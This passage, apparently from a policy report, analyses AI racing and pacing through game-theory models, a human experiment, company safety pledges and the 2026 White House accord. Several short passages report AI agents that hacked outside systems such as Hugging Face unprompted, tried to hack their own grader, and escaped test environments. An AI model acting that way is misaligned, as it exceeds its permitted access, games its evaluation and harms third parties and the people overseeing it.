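Many people have done good by defying a cautious majority, which is an obvious objection to deferring to one. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote, including people without access, might have supported him. A wider vote matters for AI too. People who thought AI too dangerous may never have learned to build it, so a vote among those who can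 build it leaves out many of its critics.

The curse does not fit the hospital case, where one rushed release did no lasting damage. But it can start a race that causes lasting damage. Once one company misjudges and releases its model, the companies that judged correctly begin to lose customers to it, and they then face a prisoner's dilemma.

### Racing past a moving threshold

In the tables, a race is a single choice, but real companies can speed up, slow down and watch one another for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model such a race between two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and ask when companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government to make them.

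At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability, written *A* for company A and *B* for company B, is the sum of its past progress. A *safety threshold*, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms face a hazard λ (lambda), roughly the chance per year of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold, but the simplest case keeps it constant.

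Company A's yearly profit is exp(α*A* − β*B*). Its own progress, *A*, raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress, *B*, lowers it at the smaller rate β. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.1, *r* is 0.15 and *g* is 0.5, and both firms start level with the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, or 10% a year. If both pace, they move at half speed and grow at 5% a year, but they avoid all danger. Joint pacing is then worth

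1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.05) = 10

times current yearly profit to each firm. Joint racing is worth 1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10 + λ), or 1 ÷ (0.05 + λ). The two are equal when the hazard is 5% a year. Below that, both firms earn more by racing together, and above it, both earn more by pacing together.

This comparison covers only cases where both firms act alike. To predict what they will do, we also need to know whether either would gain by acting differently from the other. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two cutoffs exist, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which here are 5% and 10%.

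| Yearly hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10 | 11.1 | Only racing |
| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | Only pacing |

The cutoffs reflect a tradeoff between the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down and the freedom from the hazard it can gain. A firm that slows from full speed to half speed while its rival doesn't gives up 10 percentage points of yearly profit growth. If its rival slows too, it gives up only 5, because the rival's progress hurts it less.

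Between 5% and 10%, slowing down is worthwhile for a firm only if the other firm does it too. This is the assurance game again. Both firms would prefer to slow down together, but if each expects the other to race, both will race. Trust and communication could make a great difference.

Above 10%, a firm in the lead would hold its capability at the threshold even against a rival that never slowed down, at least until the rival caught up. Only the leader can do this, because the danger depends on the more capable firm. A firm level with a racing rival gains no safety by slowing down. "Only pacing" means that pacing is an equilibrium and racing in every situation is not. It does not mean that the firms will be safe from every starting position.

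When the hazard is below 5% a year, the firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because both do best when both race. At 4% a year, they would race despite a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. Lack of trust would not be the cause, since they would reject a pact to slow down even if someone could guarantee that both would keep it. The conflict is between the firms and everyone else, and only a change in what the firms stand to gain or lose could resolve it.

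In this region, no threat can keep a firm pacing. If A races forever, it sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and B can at most catch up. A therefore earns at least the joint-racing payoff whatever B does. Fudenberg and Koh also show that, at low risk, endless joint racing is the only possible outcome if the firms discount the future heavily enough. With the numbers above, this would require *r* + λ to exceed 0.5. It does not, so other patterns may be possible, though not permanent joint pacing.

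### How pacing holds together without a contract

In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level move forward with the threshold, and a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. If A races ahead, B immediately races after it. A then gains almost no lead and ends up in a joint race, which is worth less than pacing. The firms could also make the threat explicit, with each firm pacing as long as both have always paced and racing forever otherwise.

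Fudenberg and Koh extend this second arrangement to many other ways profits might depend on capability. If the hazard is low enough to make the threat believable, firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when it pays each of them at least as much as joint racing at every level of capability they would reach.

The firms must also start pacing early enough. Suppose the hazard is 8% and two level firms are already above the threshold. They can pause until safety catches up, but while they wait they remain in danger and their profits stop growing. With the numbers above, they would pause only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years. If catching up would take longer, they would keep racing, even though pacing would have suited both if they had started earlier.

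Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because firms give up less speed by staying at the threshold. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 3%, where previously only racing was. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, because patient firms care more about dangers later in the race.

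Making a disaster less likely at a given level of capability can increase the actual danger, because it can lead firms to race. Suppose racing would carry a 6% yearly risk of disaster, and two firms are pacing instead, so in practice they face no danger. Better emergency measures then cut the risk from racing to 4%. The firms now do better by racing, and the actual danger rises from zero to 4% a year. This is a reason to combine emergency measures with rules on speed, not to refuse them.

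Firms can also cooperate for profit rather than safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for some values in the range where both equilibria exist, patient firms can earn even more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Each holds back while the other profits, and the danger continues.

### Firms that survive the disaster

In the model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, but the deaths in the hospital case would not do that. If only one disaster in ten were bad enough to ruin the firms, they would respond to a true hazard of 30% a year as if it were about 3%, apart from the effect of fines and lost sales, and they would race. When harms fall mostly on other people, profit alone gives firms much less reason to hold back than the three regions suggest.

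But executives and staff care about more than profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies are profit-seekers, but only as a kind of worst case, and they warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling. A company that expects its rivals to care only about profit will see little reason to wait for them.

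The model also has only two firms. If a third company, C, kept racing, the frontier would keep moving away from the threshold even if A and B both stopped, and they would lose growth without becoming any safer. Every additional company near the frontier would have to join too, and in an assurance game a company needs more confidence to wait for three rivals than for one. If A is 90% sure that each of three rivals will hold back, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 73% sure that all three will.

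In the model, firms can't affect how fast safety improves. This is a large simplification, since developers do much of the safety research themselves. A race could slow that research by pulling staff and computing power away from it, which would strengthen the case for pacing. But if researchers learn most from the newest AI models, as Bostrom expects, a race could also speed the research up, which would weaken the case.

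Finally, both firms know exactly where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about where it is, so even companies that sincerely want to pace may stop at different points. The most optimistic one will then be in the lead, which brings back the unilateralist's curse.

### Does it help to know how far rivals have got?

A firm can respond to a rival's racing only if it notices. In a second version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, until the firm deploys them. A firm that starts racing can then build a lead before its rival reacts. As before, the firms cannot pace when the hazard is low. When it is high, they can pace however long the delay is, and at intermediate hazards they can pace only if the delay is short enough.

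With constant hazards and the same numbers as above, their formula puts the longest workable delay at about five months at a hazard of 5.2%, two years at 6% and eight years at 8%. Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms have only a slight preference for pacing. It may matter more in reality, because in this version a model poses no danger until the firm deploys it. A model that could escape or do damage inside the company would create risks that rivals did not yet know about.

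*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In this earlier model, the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's progress. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have some *enmity*, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

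If there are *n* teams and μ is less than *e*, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*) when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when everybody knows everything, which is always higher. The formulas also cover larger values of μ and teams that know only their own capability. For two teams, they give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
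|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, skill matters a great deal, and a team that knows no team's strength, including its own, has no reason to think it must cut corners. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead. The second row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, is an exception to the general pattern. Knowing nothing is still safest, but teams are safer when they all know everyone's strength than when each knows only its own.

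The two models differ in what the teams can do with information about each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and the race ends when one team wins everything. No team can promise to slow down if a rival does, or threaten to speed up if a rival cheats, so a team that knows a rival's strength can only use this to judge how hard it must race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms keep earning and watching each other during the race, so each can make its own restraint depend on the other's.

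Information about rivals is most useful when companies already have some understanding to enforce, and it can do harm when they have none. Armstrong and colleagues themselves observe that secrecy can get in the way of trust and agreements. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using an outside evaluator to shorten the delay. This might also combine some of the benefits of information and secrecy, because the evaluator could confirm that A is keeping to an agreed pace without telling B exactly how strong A's unreleased model is.

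It also matters whether a firm can resume after stopping. In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can only stop permanently, and whose rivals learn of it after a delay. Both firms racing forever can then be an equilibrium, because each expects the other never to stop and so is unwilling to stop first. A temporary pause is much easier to offer than a permanent stop, because a firm can start again if its rival does not respond.

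### An experiment with 338 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis included 338. They played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After at least five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

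A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing their earnings.

People chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but people were not. The researchers had also predicted that people's attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how often people chose Unsafe, but they found no sign of this. They added the 10% group after seeing the first results.

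They also found, in their main analysis, that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high when the rival had just done so. This would fit an assurance game, in which each player wants to match the other. But some pairs may have played more aggressively than others from the start. In another analysis, which allowed for such differences, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and that result could be due to chance.

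The evidence for the paper's title is also weaker than the title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. Fear of falling behind may well drive real companies, but this experiment provides little evidence that it does.

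The experiment also differs from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a disaster ruins both firms. An Unsafe choice could make a rival lose points and the prize, but only the player who made it risked a setback. The players were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, competing for a few pounds, rather than executives who would have to face their rivals again.

The prize may explain why even a 90% maximum risk did not deter people. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that small lead would be enough to win the whole prize. With only a 10% chance of losing everything, that player would get about 99 points on average. If the winner had received 55 points and the loser 45, the same single Unsafe choice would have been worth slightly less than staying safe.

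## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept their promises?

A promise to hold back can stop a race if rivals believe it and would rather match it than take advantage of it. AI developers have made such promises since 2018. Many were so vague that a rival could hardly tell whether anyone was keeping them, and some let a company relax its safeguards once a competitor had done so.

### From OpenAI's charter to Seoul

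In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger for the promise.

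Such a promise could make the end of a race much less dangerous, because a leader that expects its closest rival to help rather than overtake it has less reason to skip safety work. But OpenAI decides for itself whether another project is careful enough and close enough, so it can keep competing indefinitely without clearly breaking the promise.

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025, the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such sharing might have brought the three 40s together in the hospital case. However, no member promised to delay a release because of what it learned.

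Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 stating which risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level. Companies rarely promise to stop. However, each company sets its own level. If A, B and C had each set its level at 50 new flaws a month, all three could have released their rushed models and kept the Seoul promise while the hospitals failed.

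### How well the companies scored

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined an earlier set of eight commitments, which sixteen companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They used a detailed rubric to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of a model. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

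A company that scored zero may have guarded its weights well and published nothing about it, since firms have good reasons not to describe their defences. But a rival deciding whether to trust that company sees only what it publishes, so secret precautions do little to stop a race.

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check, and twelve companies had published one by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to compare these frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. So a company could keep its Seoul promise on time and still have a weak plan. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because the older industries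 had decades and many accidents to learn from.

Neither study could tell whether a company would obey its own framework when obeying became expensive.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, has included a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

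These are serious conditions, and one careful company could meet them without doing harm, but several companies with the same clause could cause harm together. In the four-company hospital case, suppose that D rushes its model while A, B and C are still careful. Attackers find 40 flaws a month with D's model and 10 with each of the others, 70 in total. A then relaxes its safeguards until attackers find 30 a month with its model. A's model is still safer than D's, and the maintainers can handle the new total of 90. B and C reason in the same way. If all three relax their safeguards at once, the total is 130 and patients die, although each company stayed safer than D and correctly calculated that its own change alone would hurt nobody.

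The duty to acknowledge the change could prevent this if companies fulfilled it early enough. Once A has announced its 30, B can see that its own change would take the total from 90 to 110.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, had a similar exception in 2024. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is the same defence as saying the patients would have died anyway, except that Anthropic offered it in advance. But Anthropic also promised that it would then acknowledge the total risk, including its own part, and press the American government to regulate. Asking someone else to organise the protection is a large part of what philosophers such as Stephanie Collins would require of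 a company that can't protect the hospitals alone.

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. *Time* magazine reported that the company dropped the central promise of the earlier versions, not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards beforehand. Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

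Putting the duty on the leader makes some sense, because the leader can wait most easily. But as a rule for a whole industry, it would rarely bind anyone, since at most one company can be in front. If four are level, each can honestly say that it is not the leader, and none has to wait. A more useful clause would have a company promise to take twelve weeks if one other company does.

The best defence of such exits is that an unconditional promise may be worse. A company that promised to stop whatever happened might lose its place to a careless rival, or might quietly break the promise, which would be less honest than stating a condition openly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, each firm holds back precisely because it expects the other to answer racing with racing. However, that threat works only if the other firm fears it. D may not mind if A relaxes its safeguards, because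 the people who suffer are in the hospitals.

### Calls to slow down together

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing.

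The statement is a request to a government and commits no company to anything, though many of the people who signed it were in a position to commit one. They include Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, added that he would like companies to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily", before the government got involved. He also valued the statement for helping to create common knowledge, meaning that people believe coordination may be necessary and know that the others believe it too. In an assurance game, that knowledge can be the deciding reason for a wary company to wait.

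Signing is cheap, however, and a rival will learn more from a delayed model than from a name on a web page.

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to attack computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that he feared a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

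He then went further on responsibility than any of the companies' frameworks do. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and he thought it wrong to dismiss this one as a single company's failure. He wrote that every frontier developer should "act as if OAI-HF [the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident] had happened to them".

Amodei's view concerns forward-looking responsibility and does not make Anthropic answerable for what OpenAI's agents did. There is a good practical argument for it. The companies train their models in similar ways, so an accident at one is evidence about all of them, and a company that waits for its own accident before acting ignores that evidence. His view also reverses the conditional clauses, under which a rival's failure may allow a company to lower its safeguards. Amodei treats such a failure as a reason to raise them. Both ideas were in force at Anthropic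 in the same year. They can be reconciled to some extent, since one concerns what a company can learn from a rival and the other concerns which safeguards it can keep while competing with that rival, but they conflict when a rival has done something dangerous.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access of the kind its own staff have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for anyone.
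2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first promise is the only one a company can keep alone, and keeping it doesn't slow anything down. It makes sense to begin there because its main purpose is to let others verify the later promises.

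The proposal got a warmer response than such proposals usually do. Altman called the first step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). xAI head Elon Musk also said development needed to slow down. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis had supported having the ability to slow down even before the essay, as DeepMind researcher Stephanie Chan pointed out when she signed the July statement. OpenAI had published its own position a few days before Amodei did. In it, head of global affairs Chris Lehane promised to work with other developers, with or without government support, and to advocate international methods for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

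ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that safety measures have significant costs, that pacing "will be well worth this cost", and that American competitive pressure does not justify recklessness.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. How much one refusal matters depends on the danger. In the four-company hospital case, any two careful companies are enough, so the others could slow down without him. If the danger comes from whichever model is the most capable, every other company knows that one well-funded company that keeps racing can undo the restraint of the rest.

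### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the people who signed: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

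1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

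The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and committed to them whether or not that happened.

The White House called the document a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Huang said the developers were "moving together as one". But nearly all of it is a set of six separate promises. Meta can keep its promise to appoint a board committee whether or not Google does the same. Only the agreement to meet needs more than one company. The four layers don't limit how fast a company may go or require it to find out what its rivals are about to release.

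Separate promises can still do a lot of good. In the original hospital case, the companies did not need to know anything about each other to prevent the deaths. If each company's outside auditor had objected to the shortened testing and its board committee had listened, each model would have yielded 10 flaws a month and the patients would have lived.

In the good-faith version, however, each company correctly judges its own 40 flaws a month to be manageable. Under the accord, each would also have an internal team, an auditor and a committee to confirm this judgement. Even if all nine groups across the three companies were correct, none would be responsible for adding up the total number of flaws. The regular meetings are the only part of the accord where somebody might do that.

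On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before its models broke into outside systems, and that executives had dismissed the warnings (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Another internal team might have changed little, because the company already had people who saw the danger. The upper layers, an auditor and a committee of independent directors, are harder for executives to ignore, provided that warnings reach the auditor and directors.

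Nobody announced any means of enforcing the accord. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described it as a start, although they presumably wanted different next steps.

### What Anthropic did without waiting

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also announced voluntary measures Anthropic had begun to take.

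The largest measure was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they do what their developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when a company usually has strong reasons to look fast.

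Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the general aim as letting safety and security keep up with development. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause will last until the company has better classifiers, the programs that detect and block attempts at misuse, and that it has already delayed some launches. More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities. Dozens had moved earlier.

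Finally, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. The law he proposes would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long as the one his company will adopt on its own. One would expect this from a sincere company in a collective action problem, though it may look inconsistent. Anthropic would lose part of its lead by waiting 60 days alone, but little if everyone else waited too. It could make its case more convincing by naming the companies whose agreement would be enough for it to wait longer now, if the law allows such an offer.

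A company that takes these measures alone can delay the frontier by no more than its own lead. If Anthropic is two months ahead and waits six weeks, it still arrives first and the frontier is delayed by six weeks. If it is one month ahead, the same wait lets a rival arrive first, and the delay is only a month. If it is behind, waiting doesn't delay the frontier, though it may make the second model safer.

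Even those figures are too generous in practice, because a company that delays one training run keeps working. Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) published median estimates, with wide uncertainty, from the model his group, the AI Futures Project, uses to forecast AI progress. He assumes the waiting periods apply throughout the coming period of rapid progress.

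| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research arrives later by | AI that can do nearly all office work arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining would push dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though it sounds like the greater sacrifice and Lifland thinks the model's estimate is somewhat low. Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because Amodei was describing the burden on Anthropic, while Lifland was estimating the benefit to everyone else. Even a burdensome delay that gains little time is useful as a signal, since a rival that sees Anthropic accept the burden has better grounds for believing the next promise.

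Lifland thinks the measures are a step in the right direction but far too small. He would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

### Where the signatories stood in December

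The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the White House's AI task force. According to a statement reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are also to announce by that day how they will put technical controls in place, and they should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance.

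No company could therefore have missed a deadline by early December, and it is too soon to say whether the companies are keeping the accord. Its literal terms will also be easy to meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 30 December has met the deadline, even if the auditor reports after the company has released its next two models. The minimum standards are internal, and the published wording does not require the six companies to adopt the same ones.

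What the companies have done beyond the accord varies.

| Signatory | Steps taken and positions stated by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began work with outside evaluators, delayed pretraining, paused general releases, adopted a 14-day wait, disclosed four incidents |
| OpenAI | Promised to admit outside evaluators, halted one rollout, postponed selling shares to the public, disclosed testing incidents |
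| Google | Senior staff signed the July statement, and Hassabis supported having the ability to slow down |
| Meta | Disclosed a testing incident; Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown |
| xAI | Musk said that development needs to slow down |
| Nvidia | Huang signed the accord and said that safety and innovation do not conflict |

The evidence that companies have made sacrifices is strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI. For the other four, it is mostly statements and the dates they accepted on 3 December. The disclosures also deserve some credit, because they allow one company to act as if another's accident had been its own. Anthropic, for example, reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment and into other people's systems.

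AI developers don't always act in line with what they say, even those who favour pacing. The day before Amodei's second essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to AI helping to build its successors. Amodei wants to limit the speed of that process. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic itself had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

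### Companies outside the agreements

Microsoft, Amazon and the leading French developer, Mistral AI, are not among the accord's six signatories. Microsoft and Mistral did sign the Paris declaration in November, but it contains even less about what a company must do. The accord also doesn't cover smaller developers or companies that reach the frontier next year.

No Chinese developer signed the accord, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI had been one of the original sixteen signatories in Seoul. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by the industry alliance that had drafted the "Joint Pledge" in 2019. For its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade eight developers. The three Chinese companies received Ds or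 slightly worse, but so did the American companies Meta and xAI, and the top grade was a C+.

Whether an agreement can work without every developer depends on how the harm arises. Suppose all four companies in the hospital case are careful, but a fifth company, abroad, rushes. The total is 80 flaws a month, and the hospitals are safe. If a second outsider also rushes, the total rises to 120 and the hospitals are no longer safe. When harm accumulates like this, an agreement among most developers can be worth having, and each new member makes it stronger. But if a single careless release could cause a catastrophe, one outsider could cause it no matter how many others have signed.

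Outsiders also limit how long the signatories can wait. One company alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over the next, and American companies slowing down together could delay it by about as much as their lead over China. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown would accomplish most of what is needed. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. Chinese participation is desirable if a year or two of extra work would be enough, but necessary if it would take ten years.

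Amodei proposes several levels of agreement with China. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as helping people make biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI improves itself. He compares the last to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. He would also keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. This protects the lead that would let the United States slow down without falling behind, but it may also make China less willing to talk.

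In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is as far as the two governments have got so far. A Chinese developer could learn through the hotline that an American model had escaped its test environment, and could then decide to respond as if its own model had escaped.

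## Can the industry set and police its own rules?

On the day six companies signed the White House accord, President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). However, the accord gives no company the right to inspect another. Companies in some other industries do police one another, usually through a self-regulatory body, which the industry pays to set rules for its members and check that they keep them. A few of these bodies have worked very well, but others have done little beyond improving their members' image.

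### Reactor operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation did little measurable harm to the public, but the accident hurt every company that ran a reactor because frightened voters did not distinguish much between operators. Before the year ended, the American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one careless operator could ruin the rest.

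Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of about twenty people to each plant. Some are its own staff and others are engineers on loan from other operators. They spend about two weeks watching people work, then grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but once a year it reveals them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose business that plant endangers. A bad grade can also raise what an operator pays the industry's mutual insurer.

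Peer pressure did not always work. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant, but its managers made few changes. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that its senior management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. According to Rees, INPO can rely on persuasion because the companies running the plants know that the NRC can force them to comply.

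Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to around one by the early 1990s. The NRC also became stricter in those years, so we can't credit INPO with the whole drop. Inspectors from both organisations also missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

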